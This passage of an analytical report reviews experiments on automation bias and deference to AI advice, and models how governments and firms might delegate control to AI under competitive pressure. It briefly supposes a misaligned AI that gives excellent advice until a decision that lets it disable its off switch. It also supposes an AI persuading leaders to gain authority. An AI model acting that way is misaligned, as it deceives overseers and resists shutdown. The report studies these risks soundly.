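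In a follow-up trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the bias among 72 physicians who used ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of the advice's accuracy in each case, based on the judgments of three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be from about 1 to 14. A second opinion from other AIs seems to help, at least if they don't make the same mistakes as the first.

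*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial with lung pathologists in which wrong advice did much less harm. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and 12 of those (10%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The 10% can't be compared directly with the 35% for CORA, because the 120 may include readings that the pathologist would have got wrong without help.

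### Puzzles with a chatbot

Members of the public deferred far more often when they could consult a chatbot about reasoning puzzles. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. The puzzles were a well-known set that tempts people towards a quick wrong answer. The chatbot gave either the correct answer or a confident wrong one, and participants didn't know the researchers had programmed it to do so (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

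In an experiment with 359 people, those who used a chatbot followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* reports that, across all 1,372 participants, people followed wrong advice 73% of the time. The AI didn't mislead everyone who followed its wrong advice, because some would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

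In an experiment with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. The share of wrong AI advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The researchers introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so either could have caused the increase.

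The gap between the puzzle solvers and the dermatologists may be partly due to when each group could consult the AI. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, whereas the puzzle solvers could turn to the chatbot whenever they liked. This is only a reasonable guess, because the two groups also differed in expertise and had different tasks. Still, it supports the earlier suggestion that committee members should write down their views before they see the AI's recommendation.

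### The national security experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. An AI or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, which was wrong half the time, and participants could change theirs.

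The rate at which people switched rose and then fell as their knowledge of AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single score. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Their explanation is that novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those who know a lot can judge when to rely on it.

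The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was good or bad. The high end is also based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Still, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. In an exercise, a player's background in AI probably justifies changing the deference rate by a few percentage points.

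In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it, cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group.

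Those rates probably understate how often people gave in, because they include trials in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to give up. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If they did about as well in the real rounds, cadets gave up a right answer about 11% of the times they had one, and the public about 35%.

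Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the AI or analyst had undergone "extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the public responded almost the same way in both cases. Officers should give more weight to a better-tested adviser, provided the label is accurate. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference. But the public took the test three years earlier, which could also have affected the results, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved the cause.

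They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which looks like strong algorithm aversion. That figure probably includes people who simply kept a right answer that the AI agreed with. (The cadets did five easy trials each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes 519. The comparison uses 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of these trials and not only the disagreements.)

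| Experiment | Participants | Task | How often the AI was wrong | What happened when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Rating mammograms | 12 of 40, after ten correct | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Identifying aircraft | Half the time | Not reported separately; 16% to 25% switched after any AI advice |
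| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Identifying aircraft | Half the time | 8.3% of cadets' and 18.2% of the public's answers switched |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people | Reasoning puzzles | Set by the researchers | People accepted it 73% of the time |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Dermatology questions | One in eight | Physicians who had been right gave in 35% of the time |
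| 2025 trial in Pakistan | 44 physicians | Diagnosing written cases | Three of six | About three in ten lost the right diagnosis, by a rough estimate |

A designer could reasonably assume that players who form their own view first and can check the advice will follow wrong advice between one time in ten and one time in three. For players who consult the AI before forming a view, three times in four is closer to the evidence. Both estimates are starting points, taken from people working alone on short tasks.

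### How comfort grows with use

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, so they can't show how delegation changes as people get used to an AI. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed ten people over two days as they used an AI agent to organise a seminar series. The agent planned whom to contact, drafted the emails and flagged anything unusual. The invited speakers were simulated, so mistakes couldn't embarrass anyone.

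The participants' comfort with letting the agent plan rose from about 5 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale. Their comfort with letting it send emails without their approval rose from about 3 to 4.3. Their comfort with letting it send emails that clarified a misunderstanding hardly changed. One participant preferred to double-check these because they usually fell outside the plan.

So the participants were slower to hand over the step they couldn't undo. The exact scores mean little because there were ten participants, all of whom already used generative AI every day. The study also measured how people felt, not how much they delegated. When two organisers later used the system for real events, they kept the right to approve every action, which is level 2.

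A larger study, *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), found a similar drift. In it, 56 students and researchers saw an AI's answers to seven questions about short videos. After each answer, they said what they would do with a similar task. They chose to use the AI and verify its work 59% of the time, to reject its help 29%, and to delegate fully 12%. Even when they trusted the AI highly, they kept some control in 79% of cases.

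The odds that participants would choose a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each task, more than tripling between the first task and the seventh. Their trust showed no such trend. They may have been getting used to the AI or getting tired, and the study's results don't show which. The choice also had no consequences, so participants never had to do the checking they said they would do.

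### People who give up their own judgement

Experiments like these ask people about facts, whereas Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for people who let an AI decide what to believe, what to value or how to act in their own lives. The team, partly from Anthropic, had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They could usually measure only the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a conversation what the person did next.

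Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that they had acted against their own values. The last two figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never go back and say so.

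Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. Some people asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and later said "it wasn't me". When the AI risked distorting someone's view of reality, the most common subject was what another person was thinking. Leaders in a crisis also want to know that, so evidence about programmers may be a poor guide to how leaders would use an AI.

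Users rated these conversations higher than average. People apparently like being told what to do, or at least being told they are right, and may not feel it as a loss. By the study's definition, though, a person who defers to good advice in line with their own values hasn't lost anything.

### Persuasion

Several scenarios depend on an AI that can persuade leaders, as Agent-4 and Elara-3 do in the story with competing AIs. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled trials, including one by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which language models shifted people's stated positions at least as well as humans did.

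The scenarios assume much more than that. A participant who moves from "slightly against" to "unsure" on a questionnaire gives up nothing and can move back the next day, whereas a president who accepts Elara-3's deal makes a commitment that may be irreversible, probably over the objections of advisers and allies. Human persuasiveness is also a modest standard, because skilled lobbyists and diplomats try to persuade governments every day, and governments don't give them control of their missiles. But trials with existing models can't set an upper limit on what a far more capable one could do.

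There is firmer evidence that an AI can persuade people by giving reasons that look sound. When CORA made a mistake, the dermatologists abandoned a right answer in 65% of cases if its sources seemed to support the mistake, and in 8% if they didn't. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't solve the problem. Another study, by Umerenkov and colleagues, found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though they contained errors. A scenario in which an AI persuades people with a well-sourced memo is therefore easier to defend than one in which it relies on charm.

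### When following the AI is sensible

The dermatology experiment shows why a high rate of following wrong advice need not be bad. Its published counts can be used to compare what the physicians did with what would have happened if they had always followed CORA.

| Policy | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians ignore CORA | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians decide when to follow it (what happened) | 608 | 82.6% |
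| Physicians always follow it | 644 | 87.5% |
| Physicians follow it only when it is right | 692 | 94.0% |

If the physicians had always followed CORA, they would have made 92 mistakes instead of 128, even though they would have accepted all of its wrong advice. The last row shows that their own judgement could still have improved on CORA's advice, but only if they had been better at telling when it was wrong. *AI Consilium* cites similar results from general medicine, where physicians working with an AI didn't reliably outperform the AI alone in experiments by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues.

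The argument gets stronger as the AI improves. Suppose a minister is right about yes-or-no questions with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If the minister is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, the AI is right in 79% of their disagreements. If the AI is right 99% of the time, it is right in 98% of them. The minister should then overrule it only with a strong reason to think the case is an exception, such as information the AI lacks.

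The deference rate matters less than whether people can tell good advice from bad. The dermatologists accepted 64% of corrections when CORA was right and deferred to it 35% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 29 points. For the 359 puzzle solvers, the rates were 93% and 80%, a gap of only 13 points. An exercise that records only how often players agreed with the AI would miss this gap.

The calculation also holds only if the AI's mistakes are no more likely when the stakes are high. A misaligned AI could choose when to give bad advice, whereas in an experiment the researchers decide where to plant the errors. It might give excellent advice on 999 decisions and bad advice on the one that lets it disable its off switch. Based on its record, people would have good reason to follow it every time until the decision that mattered most. No accuracy rate can rule this out, so a government would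 need other evidence about the AI's aims before relying on the calculation.

### From participants to leaders

Leaders have far more at stake than anyone in these experiments, which should make them more careful. The puzzle solvers became twice as likely to reject wrong advice when they had a 20-cent incentive and quick feedback. But leaders rarely get feedback that quickly, especially on treaties.

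Leaders also have staff, whereas these participants decided alone. Suppose three advisers check a recommendation independently, and each would accept a wrong one 35% of the time. All three would accept it only about 4% of the time. If all three rely on the same AI summary, the figure could stay close to 35%. Staff also have to be willing to object. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a gap in rank or ability so wide that junior people don't voice their concerns. An adviser who doubts a superhuman AI that the president trusts would face two such gaps, one in ability with the AI and one in rank with the president. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, which could test whether staff help as much as the arithmetic implies.

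Repeated contact probably has the opposite effect. Ten correct suggestions were enough to establish an AI's credibility with radiologists, and leaders might see thousands before the first serious error. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. Leaders would be like the less experienced physicians on most of the subjects they decide, from virology to missile defence.

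The biggest difference is that a far more capable AI would give advice that nobody around the leader could check. People defer more as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Even in the aircraft experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks whose results are hard to verify require either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight, and a leader in a hurry may have neither.

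The cadets' low rate of automation bias comes only from the easier rounds, in which they could compare the aircraft with a guide. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds because one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the AI's answer. A president would also be unable to verify much of what a superhuman AI said.

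## Modelling the pressure to delegate

A government can hand decisions to an AI it distrusts. A general may believe that an AI makes dangerous mistakes and still put it in charge of air defence, because the enemy's AI can redirect its missiles faster than any officer can respond. The experiments on advice don't capture this motive, since participants lost nothing by being slower than a rival.

### The competitive argument and the replies to it

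Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call the result they expect from such pressure "gradual disempowerment". A version of their paper appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect AI to become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship, so people could lose their influence even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the process: people lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions, AI-generated content reshapes the culture, and the state becomes an effective bureaucracy in which citizens no longer take part.

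*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process in four steps. It begins when companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind companies that do. Managers surrender authority without setting out to, because keeping it costs them money straight away.

How much an organisation loses by keeping humans in control is disputed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the pressure to compete should be weighed against powerful people's selfish reasons for keeping control. It discounts by a factor of about ten the scenarios in which all humans lose power even though AIs are aligned. But if one firm tells its AI to make the firm as powerful as possible, and another adds that its managers must stay in charge, the first should win any contest close enough for the extra condition to matter. The second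 may still survive, depending on the kind of competition it faces. A slow bank can lose customers for decades, while a slow air defence can lose a war in an afternoon. An office that pays state pensions has no rival. The argument that competition pushes organisations to delegate is therefore much stronger for armies and companies than for most of the civil service.

States can also stop a rival instead of joining it or falling behind. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

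In the scenario's next step, dependence on AI creates more dependence. AI systems that began by writing emails come to run departments and supply chains too complex for any human, and only more AI can keep up with them. Jedlička objects that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues includes only feedback that makes matters worse, although people notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. The omission is real. The objection doesn't establish that resistance would be strong enough to counter the growing dependence, but a model should at least let an accident or a public backlash make delegation less attractive.

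Society then becomes entangled with AI, as people lose the skills to manage without it and switching it off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* counters that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AIs that aren't trying to sabotage them. That works if people's understanding grows faster than the difficulty of acting on it.

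In the last step, governments rely on AI for defence because they can't remove it from their armed forces without being outmatched. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the whole process as a series of small decisions that each seem sensible. Some may be sensible, since, as the reply points out, refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could also be a grave mistake.

### A rule for deciding when to delegate

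A simple rule makes the argument easier to test. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, with invented numbers, and comes from none of these papers. An actor, such as a company or a government, delegates when

g + c·r > p·L

Here *g* is the direct gain from delegating, *c* is the disadvantage of being slower than rivals if all of them have delegated, and *r* is the share of rivals who have. The terms that weigh against delegating are *p*, the actor's estimate of the chance of a serious failure, and *L*, the loss that failure would cause. Any units will work as long as they are the same throughout.

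Let g = 2, c = 10, p = 0.03 and L = 200. The expected loss from failure is 0.03 × 200 = 6. If no rival has delegated, the benefit of delegating is only 2, so the actor keeps the decision. Once more than 40% of rivals have delegated, the benefit exceeds 2 + 10 × 0.4 = 6, and the actor delegates too. If all the actors are alike, none will delegate first, but the rest will follow once more than 40% have.

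The actors all end up worse off. Each has a payoff of 0 when nobody has delegated. When everyone has, each gains 2 and expects to lose 6, for a payoff of −4. But an actor that held out alone would have a payoff of −10. All of them still think the AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

The tipping point is

r = (p·L − g) / c

so it depends heavily on *p*. If persuasion or a good record halves the believed risk to 0.015, the tipping point falls from 40% to 10%. An AI that wanted more authority would therefore not need to persuade everyone, or even most of them.

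The actor's belief about the risk can be wrong in predictable ways. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) formally models a person who can act on their own best guess, gather more information first, or delegate to an AI. People in the model delegate more if they assume the AI resembles humans in general or themselves, and those with unusual preferences delegate less. A leader who assumes the AI shares their goals has lowered *p* without learning anything about the AI.

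Actors also have to guess *r*. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who believe a sound bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, if every defence ministry believes that half its rivals have automated their air defences, all of them will automate, even if none had when the rumour began. Secret programmes and software salespeople make such mistakes likely.

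The rule can also show what a statement about acceptable risk implies about *c* and *L*. With these numbers, an actor whose rivals have all delegated accepts any risk below (2 + 10) / 200, or 6%. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk above 10%, as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be "dead than Red". If *g* stays at 2 and *L* at 200, *c* must be more than 18, which means the officials would consider falling behind more than 9% as bad as losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. To be that cautious, an actor with *g* at 2 and *c* at 10 would have to set *L* at 4 million.

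A risk that each actor finds tolerable may be intolerable for the group. If ten governments each accept a 3% chance of failure and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If all ten use the same AI and are vulnerable to the same flaw, that probability could be close to 3%, but they would all fail at once.

### How a handover starts and how fast it spreads

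If nobody wants to move first, something has to raise the share of rivals who have delegated to 40%. The most likely explanation is that actors differ in how many others must move before they do. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) illustrates the economist Thomas Schelling's work on thresholds with a party where nobody is dancing. One brave guest starts, a few others join after seeing just one person dance, and each newcomer draws in someone shyer.

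Suppose ten companies agree about everything except *p*. Their estimates are 0.9%, 1.5%, 2.0%, 2.6%, 3.2%, 3.7%, 4.3%, 4.8%, 5.4% and 5.9%. The first company delegates even though no rival has, because 0.009 × 200 is less than 2. The second delegates once more than 10% of its nine rivals have, and one in nine is 11%. The third delegates once more than 20% have, and two in nine is 22%. This continues until all ten have delegated.

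If the second company's estimate rises from 1.5% to 2.0%, it will delegate only after more than 20% of its rivals have, and only 11% have done so. The same is true of the third company, so the process stops with a single delegator. Changing one company's estimate by half a percentage point therefore changes the number of companies that delegate from ten to one. The average estimate hardly changes, so a survey of average opinion would be nearly useless for predicting the outcome.

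The rule doesn't include time. In the example, one more company delegates at each review, so the last handover comes 27 months after the first if companies review every three months, but only nine weeks after if they review every week. A facilitator who wants to know how fast people would hand over control therefore has to ask how long they wait between reviews and how long they take to connect the AI once they have decided. War could shorten both without changing anyone's opinion of the AI.

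### The cost of taking control back

So far, actors could leave as easily as they joined. Let *k* be the cost of taking control back, and set it at 5. When all rivals have delegated, an actor that hasn't yet done so joins if *p* is below 6%, as before. One that has already delegated would have to give up the direct gain, fall behind its rivals *and* pay to rebuild what it lost, so it withdraws only if

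p·L > g + c + k = 17

which means a *p* above 8.5%.

When the estimated risk is between 6% and 8.5%, two governments with the same beliefs and rivals can make opposite choices only because one delegated before the bad news came and the other didn't. An accident that raises everyone's estimate from 3% to 8% would stop new handovers without reversing existing ones. Even at the original 3%, an actor wouldn't withdraw if all its rivals did, because staying has a net loss of 4 and leaving has a loss of 5.

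Lost skills and staff are a large part of *k*. If a tax authority lets an AI choose which returns to audit, it can give the job back to its inspectors a month later. After three years, some have retired, others have moved to jobs they prefer, and nobody has trained replacements because there was no work for them to learn on. The authority would have to recruit people, find someone to train them, and put up with poor audits in the meantime. The authority may also have designed a tax code that only an AI can administer.

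The post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which this loss makes resistance harder until people can't turn back. The post accepts that account but disagrees about when the decline begins. The timing matters for a model because if people lose their skills while an AI is only advising them, *k* is already high on the day they formally hand over control.

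A careful actor would consider *k* before joining. If it sees a 20% chance of wanting to withdraw later, it should add 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the cost of delegating, which raises its tipping point from 40% to 50%. Actors that assume they can always withdraw will skip this calculation.

### What evolutionary models find

Evolutionary game theory models how behaviour spreads through a population when people copy what has worked for others. Researchers have begun to apply it to delegation, with mixed results.

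Hila's model is closest to the competitive argument. Two people each choose between using AI responsibly, which includes checking its work when necessary, and delegating to produce as much as possible. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by delegating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both are responsible than if both delegate. In a large population, it can produce what Hila calls delegation lock-in, where careful users start delegating because the majority already delegates and they can't keep up.

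Hila expresses the individual's payoff in a formula. With the letters changed to avoid a clash, it is

U(n) = Q(n)/E + b·n

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *Q* is the quality of the results, *E* is the effort they take, and *b* is the benefit of doing what others do. Past some level of adoption, *Q* falls, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. The last term keeps growing, so delegating can remain attractive while the work gets worse.

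Lock-in is one of three outcomes that Hila considers plausible. In another, a stubborn minority who care about checking or understanding keeps the population from delegating completely. In the third, organisations impose disclosure rules, audits and penalties that change the payoffs. Hila assumes the order of payoffs that creates the dilemma, and doesn't fit the model to data or estimate how likely each outcome is.

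That assumption differs from the threshold rule, under which the first actor to delegate loses by doing so. The rule becomes a prisoner's dilemma if being ahead brings a large enough prize. Hendrycks and colleagues think there could be a prize, since a state that got far enough ahead could gain lasting dominance. Suppose the prize is worth 5 to a sole delegator and shrinks to nothing as rivals catch up. The first mover now gains 2 + 5 = 7 against an expected loss of 6, so it delegates. Everyone else follows, and all of them still finish at −4.

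Delegation looks better in other models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must reach a shared target or risk losing what its members have. Groups reached the target more often when players chose a ready-made agent or programmed one to play for them. Using an agent commits a player to a plan, which they can't then abandon in anger when someone else contributes too little. In an evolutionary model of the game, choosing a ready-made agent was the most beneficial strategy in the long run.

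The agents in this result carried out fixed strategies, apart from errors, so they were very different from an AI with aims of its own. Gains from the game were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves, even though delegating was better for the group. A model in which people adopt whatever pays best would not have predicted that preference.

Han and colleagues also report that delegation makes dishonesty more likely, and that people prefer agents that let them cheat without explicitly ordering it. This suggests another component of *g*, since a minister might let an AI decide which hospitals to close partly to avoid the blame. They also describe another evolutionary model, in which people cooperated less when the AI agents around them seemed cooperative enough to exploit.

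*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people choosing AI agents to act for them in dealings with other people. Their choices determine how common each type of agent becomes. Nobody's morals change during an interaction, but a moral AI changes which actions are possible and therefore which kinds of people prosper. Over time, this can shrink the group that wants moral AI. An earlier model by Zimmaro and colleagues (2024) treated AI agents as a separate set of opponents that people meet, which suits chatbots better than delegates.

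These models show how delegation could spread, but none provides a rate that a facilitator could apply to a cabinet. Han and colleagues say that experiments still need to test such models' predictions and assumptions, and that the models have to allow for people who don't act rationally.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

| Quantity | Evidence that could set it | Where it becomes a guess |
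|---|---|---|
| Direct gain, *g* | Time and money saved on frequent tasks such as coding | The value of a better treaty |
| Cost of being slower, *c* | Customers that slow firms lose | Wars of a kind nobody has fought |
| Share of rivals, *r* | Suppliers' records and surveys about authority | Secret military and laboratory programmes |
| Believed risk, *p* | The players' own answers | Whether those answers are right about a far more capable AI |
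| Cost of failure, *L* | Past losses from ordinary failures | Losing a country's independence, or everyone's lives |
| Cost of taking control back, *k* | Drills in which staff work without the AI | The cost years after the staff have left |
| Time between reviews | How often an organisation has changed its rules before | The pace in a crisis |

A facilitator could fill in most of the middle column for code, but nearly everything is a guess for nuclear weapons, and adding decimal places wouldn't make those estimates more accurate.

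Fortunately, a facilitator doesn't have to put a value on a lost war. Three questions to each player are enough. What is the highest chance of serious failure you would accept if none of your rivals had delegated? What if all of them had? And if you had already delegated along with everyone else, what chance would make you take control back? In the example, the answers are 1%, 6% and 8.5%. The tipping point for any believed risk follows from the first two:

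r = (p − 0.01) / (0.06 − 0.01)

With *p* at 3%, the result is again 40%. People's answers may not match what they would do under pressure, so it is worth asking them before play and comparing their answers with their decisions during the exercise.

The same formula allows little precision, because small differences in *p* change its result. At a *p* of 1%, an actor is on the verge of delegating alone, and at 6% it won't delegate even if everyone else has. Informed people could easily disagree sixfold about the risk from an AI nobody has built, and that is enough to cover every possible result. Facilitators should run an exercise with several values of *p*, because choosing only one largely determines the outcome.

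### What an agreement among rivals changes

An agreement that keeps *r* at zero removes the competitive pressure. With the original numbers, an actor then delegates only if it thinks the risk is below 1%, compared with a threshold of 6% when all its rivals have delegated.

It also helps actors that have already delegated, because they can withdraw together without anyone falling behind. Each then gives up only *g* and incurs *k*.

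| | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws alone if the risk exceeds | 6.5% | 8.5% | 11% |
| Withdraws with everyone else if the risk exceeds | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6% |

At a believed risk of 3%, a joint withdrawal is worthwhile when *k* is 1 but not once it reaches 5. Rivals that wait a few years to negotiate may therefore find that withdrawing together is no longer worthwhile, even if their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

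The agreement has to be stronger if there is a prize for going first. Without a prize, nobody wants to delegate while the others hold back, so each side mainly needs reassurance that the others will hold back too. With the prize of 5, a side gains 1 by cheating, so the agreement needs a penalty. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 to outweigh that gain.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt to AI development would last, because militaries want the dangerous capabilities and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Under the rule, actors respond to the share of rivals they suspect of cheating. A treaty that everyone has obeyed can therefore still collapse if each actor believes that more than 40% of the others are cheating.

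Inspection is the usual remedy. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for harmful behaviour in AI systems.

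Delegation may be harder still to verify. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but an army whose officers study each of the AI's recommendations has the same computers, screens and rules as one whose officers approve everything. The inspector could tell them apart only from records of the officers' refusals, which no army would willingly show to an enemy.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which aim at openness and cooperation without setting limits. Rivals could, for example, invite each other to watch drills in which officers run air defence without the AI. A successful drill would show that the host can still take back control, but not who makes the decisions on an ordinary day.

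## Weighing the objection that people would not hand over so quickly

Imagine a company offers a country's benefits agency an AI that judges disability claims more accurately than its staff. The law requires an official to decide, so parliament has to amend it, which takes a year. Buying the system takes nine months, a trial takes six and retraining the staff takes three, bringing the total to 30 months. Then the AI refuses a dying man's claim, a newspaper finds out and the minister suspends the system. In the scenario with competing AIs, many governments take at most three weeks to go from giving an AI minor tasks to letting it aim missiles. Even if the agency did everything ten times as fast, it would need three months.

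The objection combines four claims: institutions are slow, AI's abilities have had less effect than people expected, people pull back after bad signs, and scenario authors write humans as passive. It could hold even if AI is powerful and officials are unwise, because it requires only that organisations stay roughly as slow as they were with earlier technologies and that people react to warnings. The evidence is much better for some of the four claims than for others.

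### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI normal in the way electricity is, meaning that it may transform the economy, but over decades. They argue that inventing new methods, developing products and deciding to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. In the future they describe, people and organisations stay in control, and a growing share of people's work is controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities.

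They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. That is a good reason for caution, but hospitals were already using the tool when outsiders discovered how badly it performed.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a time of much stronger AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. Their examples of resistance include opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. But they regard some resistance as harmful and want to reform institutions, for instance by asking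 whether drug testing could be faster. The friction they describe may therefore shrink, partly through the reforms they support.

The main reply is that a handover may need only a few laboratories and officials. The makers of a medical AI have to persuade thousands of hospitals, along with their insurers and regulators, but a laboratory that wants its AI to choose the next experiments has to persuade its own research directors, and it doesn't need to buy the AI because it made it. In *AI 2027*, the inner circle is 250 people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains that the argument from slow adoption was about the labour market, and that the original essay made a different argument about misuse. Because the slow-adoption argument concerns the whole economy, it doesn't show that a single laboratory would be slow to hand over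 control.

This reply has a limit too. A laboratory can hand over its own research, and may put itself at the AI's mercy by doing so, but it can't hand over a country's missiles or tax system. To hand those over, the AI's supporters would have to deal with generals, civil servants, courts and contractors, many of whom would lose influence.

Friction also slows the transfer of formal authority much more than it slows deference to AI. A minister who follows an AI's advice on everything is still at level 1, so parliament doesn't have to amend any law. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI oracles. If that reading is right, AI could look normal to a lawyer while companies handed over most of their important decisions. Liability wouldn't prevent this, because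 the cheapest way to comply with a rule that a person must answer for each decision is to employ someone to sign off on what the AI decides.

Institutions that are slow to hand control to AI are also slow to restrain it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Anthropic's chief executive for expecting powerful AI within a year or two while proposing to start with transparency laws and add stricter rules later. Governments may not add the stricter rules in time. They discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing, in November 2026, to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two more years to draft the text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding.

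Slowness therefore protects human control where a person decides unless someone changes the rules, as at the benefits agency, but weakens it where an AI may act unless someone forbids it, as in most software companies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) argues for preventing AI from autonomously controlling critical systems, which would be unnecessary if slowness reliably kept people in control.

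### The gap between capability and effect

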